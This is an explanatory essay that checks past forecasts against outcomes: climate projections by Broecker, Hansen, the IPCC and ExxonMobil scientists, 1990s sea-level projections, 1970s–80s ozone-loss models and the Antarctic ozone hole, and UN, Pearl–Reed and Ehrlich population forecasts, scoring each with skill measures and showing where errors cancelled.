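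Broecker's 1975 projection combined the effect of carbon dioxide with natural cycles. *Climatic Change* (Broecker, 1975) assumed that fuel use would grow by 3 per cent a year and that half of the resulting carbon dioxide would stay in the air, which gave concentrations of 373 parts per million for 2000 and 403 for 2010. *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* (dana1981, 2011), a post on the website Skeptical Science, gives the actual values as 369 and 390. To calculate the warming, Broecker assumed that every 10 per cent increase in carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 0.3 °C.

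The cycles came from an ice core drilled at Camp Century in Greenland. The ratio of two kinds of oxygen in the ice depends on the temperature when the snow fell, and Danish researchers had found that this ratio rose and fell in cycles of 80 and 180 years. Broecker scaled these cycles to fit the past century of temperatures and extended them forward. They implied that natural cooling had been hiding the effect of carbon dioxide since 1940 and would end within about a decade; warming began in 1976.

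Later ice cores from elsewhere in Greenland did not show the cycles. Broecker concluded in 2017 that the Camp Century record probably reflected a North Atlantic weather pattern, not global temperature, and called his success "dumb luck".

Broecker judged his forecast too harshly. His table attributes 0.29 °C of warming to carbon dioxide by 1970 and 1.10 °C by 2010, an increase of about 0.8 °C. The world warmed by about 0.7 °C over those forty years. He relied on cycles that don't exist to predict when the warming would start, but his carbon dioxide figures alone were enough to predict roughly how much. He was lucky about the amount too, because he left out aerosols and other greenhouse gases, whose cooling and warming effects roughly cancelled after 1975.

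### Did the projections run hot?

Critics have long complained that climate models exaggerate warming. The economist Ross McKitrick (2017), in *Are Climate Models Overstating Warming?*, notes that several authors, including the IPCC, had found that models overstated the warming of recent decades. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., commenting below Schmidt's article, wrote that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He had also argued in 2008 that successive IPCC projections were inconsistent with one another.

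Pielke is correct that Scenarios A and B were too warm, based on the published numbers. The IPCC's 1990 projection was also too warm, by roughly 37 per cent up to 2017. Hausfather and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the projected forcing, which in the IPCC's case grew 55 per cent too fast. They found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming across the 17 projections.

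Much of the criticism dates from a period of slow warming after 1998. From 1998 to 2012, the observed trend lay at the lower edge of 114 model simulations. Max Planck Society's *Global warming slowdown* reports an analysis that found no systematic model error behind this gap. Random fluctuations can easily dominate a 15-year trend. Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues (2022), in *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections*, tested three later generations of models and found that they projected slightly less warming than occurred.

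The years 2023, 2024 and 2025 have since become the three warmest on record. Adding the years since 2017 to NASA's record raises the trend since 1988 from about 0.20 to 0.23 °C per decade. Scenario B's trend was therefore too high by roughly a third, rather than about a half. The IPCC's 1990 forecast for 2025 can now be checked too. *Keeping it simple* (2015), a paper by critics of the models, quotes it as "about 1 °C above the present value by 2025", with a range of 0.7 to 1.5 °C. NASA's trend gives a rise of about 0.8 °C from 1990 to 2025, so the central figure was about a quarter too high and the outcome is near the bottom of the range.

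The recent warmth has brought observed temperatures closer to the projections that ran hot and further from the cooler ones, such as Hansen's Scenario 2a. It is too early to give the models much credit for this. A strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024. *Global warming has accelerated* (2025), by Hansen's group, argues that the change will last and attributes much of it to cleaner shipping fuel, which has reduced the aerosols that reflect sunlight. If this is right, the real forcing has also grown faster. The old projections would then be closer to the observed temperature even though their physics was no better than it looked in 2017.

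### Does the correction excuse too much?

An engineer who used Scenario B in 1988 to design a reservoir for the climate of 2017 would have planned for about 50% more warming than occurred. The model was nearly right about warming per unit of forcing, but that would not have helped the engineer, for whom the relevant score was 0.48.

The correction is still fair for judging whether to trust the physics. Hansen's group published their assumptions about gases in advance, so they weren't chosen afterwards to excuse the error. The correction also makes some forecasts look much worse, as it did Mitchell's. But it only partly defends Scenario B. When Hansen's group called that scenario the most plausible, they were also making a judgement about future emissions, which turned out to be wrong, partly because governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer.

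The engineer would have done better to use all three scenarios. Scenario A projected about 60 per cent too much warming and Scenario C about a third too little, so the observed warming fell within their range. But the range was very wide, and Hansen's group attached no probabilities to it.

### ExxonMobil's projections

Oil company scientists were making similar projections, many of them in private. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil staff. They found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had modelled 12 of these themselves and taken the other four from outside research. Ten of the 16 matched the observed warming over time when scored by the same methods up to 2019, and 12 matched after the correction for forcing. Their average skill was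 0.67 on both measures, almost the same as for the academic and government models.

The company's record is useful because many of these projections were never meant for publication, so they can't have been remembered only because they came true. The earliest projection, from 1977, failed badly, with a skill score of −0.22, meaning a forecast of no change would have been closer. At the other extreme, a 1985 projection by Martin Hoffert and Brian Flannery scored 0.99.

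Exxon's best-known graph, from a 1982 internal briefing, scores 0.82 for warming over time but only 0.37 for warming per unit of forcing, so much of its accuracy also came from errors that cancelled out. Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and Supran and colleagues judge that prediction accurate. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, still wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

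Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and they disclose this in the paper. The paper's range of 63 to 83 per cent for accurate projections comes from two ways of counting, with ten of 16 projections giving the lower figure and ten of 12 separate graphs and tables giving the higher. These results add less independent support for climate models than their number suggests, because Exxon's scientists used the same physics as everyone else and often worked with academic co-authors.

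### Sea level

Sea level is harder to project than temperature because it also depends on how ice sheets behave. In its second report, published in 1996, the IPCC put the most likely rise over the next 30 years at almost 8 centimetres, and satellites have measured 9 centimetres. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, and Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* summarises it.

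Compared with a forecast of no change, the IPCC's skill is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.9. A stricter baseline is the average twentieth-century rate of about 1.8 millimetres a year, which would have predicted a rise of 5.4 centimetres and missed by 3.6 centimetres. The IPCC's skill against that baseline is still about 0.7, which is more impressive because the rate of rise doubled over the 30 years.

Errors again partly offset each other in the total. The IPCC underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but its total was only about 1 centimetre short, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than a centimetre. It underestimated the ice contribution partly because scientists in the mid-1990s knew little about how warm seawater can melt the Antarctic ice sheet from below. Greenland's glaciers have also flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw.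 This is a poor sign for forecasts to 2100, because the ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by many metres. Their collapse, though unlikely this century, would raise it by far more than any error in the other contributions.

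## Ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons

Forecasts of damage to the ozone layer missed a process and were much less accurate than the sea-level projections of the 1990s, which came out nearly right despite largely leaving out one way for ice to melt. In 1985 one model projected a 2 to 3 per cent loss of ozone at the poles, but measurements published that year showed that about 30 per cent was already disappearing over Antarctica each October.

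Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living cells. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are very stable compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, recount that when James Lovelock's group measured the two most common, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in 1971, the air still contained almost all that manufacturers had ever made.

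In 1974 Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that these gases would break apart in the stratosphere and that their chlorine would destroy ozone.

### The chlorine cycle

Winds mix CFCs around the world and slowly carry them upwards. The ozone layer shields them from the ultraviolet light that can split them, so they survive until they have risen through much of it. Breakdown becomes significant at about 24 kilometres. For CFC-11 the first step is

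CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → Cl + CCl₂F

The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then loses it to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the last two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again. Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, estimates that an average chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it drifts back down and rain washes it out.

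Chlorine in the stratosphere is usually bound in compounds that do not attack ozone. It reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), and chlorine monoxide (ClO) combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they hold chlorine until sunlight or further reactions slowly release it.

The second step of the cycle needs free oxygen atoms. Ultraviolet light makes them by splitting oxygen and ozone molecules, so they are plentiful only in the upper stratosphere. Chemists therefore expected the main ozone loss at about 40 kilometres. In the models of 1985, releasing CFCs indefinitely at the 1980 rate removed 60 to 80 per cent of the ozone at that height. But ozone is most concentrated between 15 and 25 kilometres, where the cycle runs slowly, so the predicted ozone loss for the whole column of air was less than 10 per cent.

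### Eleven years of changing predictions

In 1975, Rowland and Molina calculated that 15 to 20 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost if chlorofluorocarbon releases continued at the same rate. The US National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the question every few years, and a large international assessment did the same in 1985. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues wrote that assessment's chapter on forecasts, *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*.

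| Report | Assumed CFC emissions | Eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, 1976 | Constant at the 1973 rate | About 7% |
| Academy, 1979 | Constant at the 1977 rate | 16.5% |
| Academy, 1982 | Constant at the 1977 rate | 5–9% |
| Academy, 1984 | Constant at the 1980 rate | 2–4% |
| International assessment, 1985 | Constant at the 1980 rate | 5–9% |

These projections all assume constant emissions, but later accounts sometimes misstate this. Douglass and colleagues describe the 1982 figure as the loss after 100 years if CFC use "continued to grow at the 1977 rate". The Academy had assumed that production would stay at its 1977 level until the atmosphere reached a balance. The difference is large because CFC emissions were growing by 9 per cent a year in the early 1970s, a rate that doubles them every eight years. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air and CFC-12 about 100,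 so even with constant emissions the full loss would have taken more than a century.

The emissions assumptions in the table differ slightly, but this explains little of the variation. A group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California repeated the same calculation almost every year with the latest chemistry, always assuming that CFC releases would stay at the 1974 rate. According to Johnston and colleagues, the group predicted an ozone loss of 14 per cent in 1975, 7 in 1977, 19 in 1979, 5 in 1981, 4 in 1984 and 7 in 1985.

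Most of these swings came from changing estimates of hydroxyl (OH), a fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl speeds up ozone loss from CFCs in two ways. It frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, and it converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind chlorine in chlorine nitrate. Laboratories kept revising the rates of the reactions that control hydroxyl, and whenever a revision implied more hydroxyl at around 25 kilometres, the predicted ozone loss went up. Scientists had no good measurements of hydroxyl at that height to check the models against.

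The same revisions had the opposite effect on forecasts of ozone loss from supersonic aircraft. In the early 1970s, airlines and governments were planning fleets of these aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides that also destroy ozone. Since hydroxyl removes nitrogen dioxide, more hydroxyl meant less damage from aircraft. In 1974 the Livermore group calculated that a large fleet would reduce ozone by 10 per cent. Its calculations showed a 4 per cent increase in 1978 and a 7 per cent reduction in 1981. Rowland complains that people in aeronautics and at the US Department of Transportation held on to the reassuring result for nearly a decade after the models had changed again.

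The Academy's 1979 analysts also underestimated how much errors in reaction rates could change their estimate. They calculated an uncertainty factor of 1.72 at two standard deviations, so the true loss should have about a 95 per cent chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.72 and the estimate multiplied by 1.72. For their estimate of 16.5 per cent, that range is 9.6 to 28 per cent. Three years later, the Academy's new range of 5 to 9 per cent lay entirely below it. One cause was that the 1979 analysts had ignored errors in how the rates change with temperature. When Johnston and colleagues included those errors for just nine reactions, they got a factor of 1.84 at one standard deviation, or about 3.4 at two.

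By the mid-1980s, carbon dioxide and methane were also complicating the models. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and extra methane ties up chlorine. If both gases kept increasing, some of the simpler models predicted almost no change in total ozone, or even a small rise. Johnston and colleagues thought that future levels of these gases might soon become the largest source of uncertainty.

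### The 1985 uncertainty analysis

Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass produced the most thorough error estimate in the 1985 assessment, using a model from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They gave every input a probability distribution based on its measurement error. They then drew a value for each at random, ran the model until ozone settled at a new level, and repeated this 329 times. Unlike changing one input at a time, this Monte Carlo analysis shows what happens when several inputs are wrong at once.

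With the recommended reaction rates and CFC releases at the 1985 rate, the model predicted an ozone loss of 5.0 per cent. The average loss across the 329 runs was 6.2 per cent (5.7 per cent in the chapter's summary), with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. The most common loss was 2 to 3 per cent, but some runs predicted far larger losses.

Stolarski and Douglass then narrowed the range by checking the runs against the real atmosphere. Many runs used reaction rates that were within the laboratory errors but gave the wrong amounts of nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide or chlorine monoxide at 25 kilometres. They discarded these and kept 125 runs, whose average loss was 3.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. These figures are for releases at the 1980 rate, which contain only about 2 per cent less chlorine than releases at the 1985 rate, so nearly all of the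 change came from discarding those runs.

Johnston and colleagues welcomed the method and hoped it would cut the uncertainty from reaction rates to a factor of two. They suggested that, with another factor of two from air movement, the overall uncertainty in predictions might be as little as a factor of four. They also warned that uncertainties from unknown chemicals or reactions "cannot be quantified".

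### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from the Halley research station on the Antarctic coast. October ozone had fallen by about 30 per cent since the 1960s. The loss occurred only in spring, and later work placed it in the lower stratosphere, where nobody had expected chlorine to destroy much ozone.

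This 30 per cent is more fairly compared with the results of models that distinguished latitudes than with the 3.0 per cent of the screened analysis, which was an eventual average for the whole world. One such model, from the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, gave a loss of 2 to 3 per cent from the polar column by the mid-1980s. Against a baseline of no change, a forecast of 2.5 per cent scores 1 − 27.5/30, or about 0.08, so it was hardly better than predicting no loss. Johnston and colleagues noted the Antarctic result "with great interest" but thought it premature to say more.

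Analysts also missed losses elsewhere, partly because they trusted the models. The models predicted similar losses in every season, so analysts gave most weight to summer readings, which vary less from year to year. Researchers later looked at each month separately. At Arosa in Switzerland, which has the longest nearly continuous record, they found that ozone had declined after 1970 in every month of the year, but most between November and March.

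### What the models lacked

In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. At 20 kilometres the temperature stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October, cold enough for thin clouds to form even in very dry air. On these cloud particles the two reservoirs react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, and even weak sunlight can split it. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and the larger ones fall out of the stratosphere. This removes nitrogen that would otherwise return the chlorine to an unreactive form.

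This alone would not have made an ozone hole. The cycle that Molina and Rowland proposed needs free oxygen atoms, and the low polar sun produces very few of them in the lower stratosphere. A second cycle does without them:

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Overall, two ozone molecules become three oxygen molecules. Chemists call Cl₂O₂ the ClO dimer because it is two ClO molecules joined together. Bromine, largely from fire extinguishers and a farm fumigant, takes part in a related cycle. Once the sun returns in late August, these cycles destroy 1 to 2 per cent of the ozone a day, and by early October almost none remains between altitudes of about 16 and 20 kilometres.

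Some of this was known or suspected in 1985. Explorers had reported the polar clouds around the beginning of the century. Johnston and colleagues listed the reaction between the two reservoirs, which was very slow in the gas phase but fast on the walls of laboratory vessels. They thought it might also happen on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, and put it in a class of reactions of "potential, but as yet unproven, importance". The other class they singled out involved sodium from meteors, which has no part in the accepted explanation of the ozone hole. Without experiments, they could not reliably tell which class mattered.

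The Monte Carlo analysis could not have found the error because it varied only the rates of reactions already in the model. The screening did not help either. It cut the standard deviation by more than half, but it checked gases at 25 kilometres and so could not reveal missing chemistry in the cold air lower down over the pole. Even if a forecaster had added the surface reaction at a high rate, the model would still have predicted far too little ozone loss without the dimer cycle.

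### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987. Its first version cut emissions by only 20 per cent in 1994 and a further 30 per cent in 1999. Later amendments ended CFC production.

The treaty was only partly a response to the forecasts in the table. Douglass and colleagues call the losses in the ozone hole a "vivid backdrop" to the negotiations, though scientists were still debating what caused the hole. The forecasters correctly identified the cause but misjudged the size and location of the damage. Their work still gave governments a reason to suspect CFCs before anybody had explained the hole.

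Because emissions fell almost to zero, nobody can test the prediction of what constant emissions would have done. Scientists instead simulate the "world avoided" by the treaty. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions of CFCs and related bromine compounds grow by 3 per cent a year. October ozone over Antarctica is routinely below 100 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) by 2014, compared with about 150 in a simulation with the treaty. By 2060 it is below 50, compared with more than 300, and ozone losses are severe worldwide.

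An earlier simulation by Paul Newman's group, which assumed 3 per cent annual growth, projected the loss of about two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. With the same growth rate, the 1985 models projected a loss of about 10 per cent after 70 years. The two are not fully comparable, because the 1985 case counted only CFC-11 and CFC-12 and allowed for increases in methane and carbon dioxide. Comparing models also cannot replace a measurement, but it suggests that the 1985 models greatly underestimated the ozone loss that rapid growth would cause.

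Ozone measurements near 40 kilometres can still test one part of the original theory. Molina and Rowland's cycle has most of its effect around that altitude, where ozone declined until the late 1990s and has slowly increased since, as expected if chlorine is the cause. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026), an annual review, compares measurements at about 42 kilometres with a set of modern simulations.

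### Forecasts of recovery

A 2022 assessment forecast that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. They peaked around 2000, so at the same pace the rest of the decline would take another 50 years, until about 2075. That crude extrapolation is roughly consistent with the forecast for the Antarctic, though ozone also depends on temperature and winds.

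One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of a long-term trend, as the last two years show. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, reports an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and attributes the size to an unusually strong polar vortex.

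Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. The average area in 2025 was about 18.7 million square kilometres, and the weather changed it by more than 6 million in a single year. Because the area varies this much, it takes many years of data to detect the recovery from the size of the hole.

WMO and the UN Environment Programme have published the executive summary of their next *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The full report is due at the end of the year. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

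The recovery dates depend on emissions, as the original forecasts did. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the recovery. *Repair delayed* (2026), a news report in Down To Earth, says that such leaks and space debris could delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

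## World and national population

The ozone models of 1985 lacked a crucial process. One of the best-known early forecasts of the American population contained no processes at all, only a curve that matched past census counts. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses of 1790 to 1910. The curve looks like a stretched S. Growth is nearly exponential at first, adds the most people per year when the population reaches half its maximum, and then fades away:

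P = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here P is the population in year t, K is the maximum, r is the growth rate while the population is small, and t₀ is the year it reaches half of K. Pearl and Reed's fit gave a maximum of 197 million, an early growth rate of 3.1 per cent a year and a halfway point in 1914.

| Census | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
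| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 2000 | 185 | 281 |

In 1950, after thirty years, the curve was still within 2 per cent of the count. This was partly luck, because births had fallen in the Depression and recovered after the war. The population passed the supposed maximum in about 1967 and is now around 340 million.

The maximum was a weak guess even in 1920. In a logistic curve, the maximum is twice the population at the halfway point, where growth begins to slow. The data ended four years before that point, so Pearl and Reed had to infer the maximum from a slowdown that no census had yet recorded. A straight line that added the 16 million people of 1900–1910 in every later decade would have given 236 million for 2000. That forecast would have been off by 45 million, while the logistic curve was off by 96 million, so the curve's skill against this baseline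 is 1 − 96/45, or −1.1. The geologist M. King Hubbert later applied the same kind of curve to oil.

American demographers of the 1930s and 1940s used a better method, projecting births, deaths and migration separately, but their forecasts were less accurate. During the Depression women were having barely enough children to replace the population, and the forecasters expected fertility to stay low. In 1947 Pascal Whelpton and colleagues projected for the Census Bureau that the population would peak at about 165 million around 1990, but it passed that level in 1955. The baby boom had already begun when they published, but they took it for a brief postwar rebound. Fertility rose from little more than two children per woman in the 1930s to nearly 3.8 in 1957.

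### The cohort-component method

Whelpton's approach is now standard, and demographers call it the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The English economist Edwin Cannan had used an early form of the method in 1895.

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 people aged 20 to 24, half of them women. If 99.5 per cent of them survive the next five years, and 10,000 more people of that age arrive than leave, the number aged 25 to 29 in five years' time will be

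1,000,000 × 0.995 + 10,000 = 1,005,000

If the women have an average of 0.1 children each per year, they will have about 500,000 × 0.1 × 5 = 250,000 babies over five years. If 98 per cent of the babies survive, there will be 245,000 children under five. The demographer does the same for every other age group, adds up the children and then starts again from the new population.

If the women have only 0.08 children a year, the forecast of their children is 25 per cent too high, but the forecast of everybody already born is unaffected. The error reaches the adult population only when those children grow up. It then compounds, because the forecast also includes the children of people who were never born.

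The National Research Council found that 15-year UN projections for Europe and North America overestimated the number of children under five by 12 per cent. They underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by the same percentage, because old people lived longer than the forecasters expected. For people between about 15 and 64, the errors in major world regions stayed within 2 per cent.

### The UN's world forecasts

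In 1944 the demographer Frank Notestein told a conference in Chicago that planners should assume a world population of at least 3 billion by 2000, but the world passed that number in about 1960. Buettner (2020), a former official of the UN Population Division, writes in *World Population Prospects*, a history of the UN's projections, that the estimate "failed spectacularly". Notestein became the division's first director, and its later forecasts were much more accurate.

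The table gives the UN's medium forecasts of world population in 2000, from the UN Population Division's *World Population Totals for 1980*. That report dates the 1958 forecast to 1957. The National Research Council compared such forecasts with the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion, but the last column uses the UN's current estimate of about 6.17 billion.

| Forecast | Figure for 2000 (billions) | Error against 6.06 billion | Error against 6.17 billion |
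|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6.28 | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| 1963 | 6.13 | +1.2% | −0.6% |
| 1968 | 6.49 | +7.1% | +5.2% |
| 1973 | 6.25 | +3.1% | +1.3% |
| 1980 | 6.12 | +1.0% | −0.8% |
| 1990 | 6.26 | +3.3% | +1.5% |
| 1998 | 6.06 | 0 | −1.8% |

The National Research Council thought it "somewhat surprising" that all the past forecasts of world population in 2000 were too high. Most of that bias disappeared when the estimate of the 2000 population was revised upward. The 13 forecasts made from 1958 to 1996 were on average 2.4 per cent too high against the old estimate, but only 0.6 per cent too high against the current one. By the current estimate, the UN's 1998 forecast, made two years ahead, was as far out as its 1958 forecast, made 42 years ahead.

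Estimates of past population are often revised because many countries count their people rarely or badly. The UN changed its yearbook figure for the world population of 1950 seventeen times between 1951 and 1996. Nigeria's 1991 census found 88 million people when demographers had expected 123 million. Bhutan reported about a million inhabitants when it joined the UN in the early 1970s, and the UN based its projections on that number for three decades. After a census in 2005, the UN cut its estimate of Bhutan's 1970 population to 297,000.

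### Errors that cancelled

The 1958 forecast looks less impressive at intermediate dates. It gave 4.22 billion for 1980, about 5 per cent too low, but rose above the actual population before 2000. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared the forecast birth and death rates with the actual rates up to 1990. The forecasters assumed a death rate of 25 per thousand throughout the 1950s, falling to 17 from 1975. On average, they expected 7.0 too many deaths and 5.5 too many births a year per thousand people. These errors nearly cancelled, so the forecast growth rate was only about 1.5 per thousand too low.

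Until 1975 the forecast overestimated deaths by more than births, so its population grew too slowly. After that it overestimated births by more, and its population grew too fast. Correcting the death rates but not the birth rates would have made the forecast much worse, with a population roughly a quarter too high by 1990.

Such cancellation is common. In *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, Bulatao examined seven UN and World Bank forecasts from 1973 to 1994, country by country. In 41 per cent of cases the forecasters expected too many births and too many deaths, and in another 20 per cent too few of both. Economic development tends to lower fertility and mortality together, so a forecaster who misjudges its pace makes offsetting errors in both. Offsetting errors in births, deaths, migration and the starting population hid about 40 per cent of the error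 in the typical country projection.

Errors also cancel between countries. In projections 5 to 15 years ahead, the average error for a country was seven or eight times the error for the world total. Projections were usually too low for China and too high for Nigeria.

### An apparent conflict over the 1950s

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that none of the UN's world projections since 1968 was off by more than 5 per cent. A note in the article, citing a 2001 paper by Keilman, says that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 per cent. The National Research Council, however, reports an error of only 3.6 per cent for the 1958 projection.

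The UN published three sets of world population forecasts in the 1950s, and only the last extended to 2000. For 1980, the 1951 forecast gave 3.28 billion and the 1954 forecast 3.63 billion. The actual population was about 4.45 billion, so they were 26 and 18 per cent too low. An evaluation limited to forecasts for 2000 therefore leaves out the two worst.

The 1951 forecasters started from too small a population, partly because they were working before China's 1953 census, which added 100 million people to the estimated total. According to Keilman's *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections* (1997), they also assumed that death rates would stay at their 1946–48 levels. Antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides soon brought those rates down quickly in poor countries.

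### Why the world total was easy

Population changes slowly. In 1998 the World Bank projected that about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050. Forecasters also took more care over large countries, which affect the world total most. The National Research Council found that 20-year projections had an average error of 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million people, but only 4 per cent for countries with 100 million or more, which hold about 60 per cent of the world's population.

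The cohort-component method deserves less credit for accurate forecasts than its reputation suggests. The UN used simpler methods before 1963 and first projected the world country by country in 1968. Its 1958 forecast, made before both changes, was remarkably accurate, and the 1968 forecast was the least accurate of all those for 2000. Keilman attributes that error mainly to overestimating India's population growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year and to unexpected falls in birth rates in Europe and the Americas.

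The UN's 1958 forecast of world population in 2000 was clearly more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation, but its advantage over a constant growth rate is within the uncertainty of the data. By current estimates, the world had 2.49 billion people in 1950 and 2.91 billion in 1958, or growth of about 1.95 per cent a year. Continuing at that rate to 2000 gives roughly 6.6 billion, which is 0.4 billion off. The UN's forecast was 0.11 billion off, a skill of about 0.7 relative to that baseline. But the baseline depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody knew precisely in 1958. At 1.8 per cent a year it gives about 6.2 billion, which is closer than the UN's forecast. A straight-line extrapolation gives only 5.1 billion.

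The evidence for individual countries is firmer. In an appendix, the National Research Council compared nine sets of forecasts by the UN, the World Bank and the Census Bureau with forecasts from simple rules. The table gives the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low, after correction for mistakes in the starting population.

| Years ahead | Forecasts | Same growth rate as the past five years | No change | Skill against same growth rate |
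|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 17.4% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 10.4% | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.28 |
| 30 | 15.6% | 22.6% | 41.0% | 0.31 |

Over five or ten years, the demographers' forecasts were barely more accurate than assuming a constant growth rate. Their advantage increased over longer periods, probably because a constant rate ignores the age structure and the tendency of high fertility to fall, which matter more as the years pass. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, since the simple rules used the UN's 1998 estimates of past population and growth rates, which were better than anything available when the forecasts were made.

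Without the correction, the forecasts were off by an average of just under 5 per cent at five years and 17 per cent at thirty. At thirty years, they were more than 30 per cent too high for one country in ten and more than 20 per cent too low for another one in ten. Wars and other upheavals explain many of the worst cases, such as Lebanon, Liberia and Kuwait. Migration was especially hard to foresee. In 38 per cent of comparisons, the forecasters got even its direction wrong, predicting net immigration when there was net emigration, or the reverse.

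The accuracy of the world total is therefore of little use to a government planning schools, which needs to know how many young children its own country will have. Forecast errors are among the largest for that age group, and in a forecast for a single country, opposite errors in other countries don't cancel them.

### Ehrlich's famines

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, the year of the UN's least accurate forecast for 2000. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade, so his forecast was about a hundred times too high.

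Ehrlich was fairly accurate about population. His doubling time of about 35 years, applied to the 1968 population of 3.5 billion, gives 6.6 billion for 2000, which is 7 per cent too high and only slightly worse than the UN's forecast of the same year. He was wrong about food. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972 as farmers adopted high-yielding varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. World food production per person had also been rising since the early 1950s, so extending that trend would have given a much better forecast.

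Ehrlich's famine forecast was not self-defeating, although his defenders sometimes argue that his warning helped to prevent the famines. He had ruled out prevention by saying the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The timing doesn't fit the defenders' argument either, because India had imported 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book appeared.

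Forecasters also had more information about future population than about future harvests. Most of the adults of 1990 were already alive in 1968, so demographers could count them, at least roughly. A harvest depends on what farmers plant that year, and the yield of a new variety can change within a few seasons.

### Falling fertility and the projected peak

Fertility is now the main uncertainty in world forecasts, and it has been falling faster than the UN expected. In 2019 the UN projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be rising slowly. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the UN Population Division's newest projection, puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion in 2100. The figure for 2100 is 700 million, or 6 per cent, lower than the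 UN expected in 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

China accounts for much of the change. The UN now expects the country's population to drop from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*.

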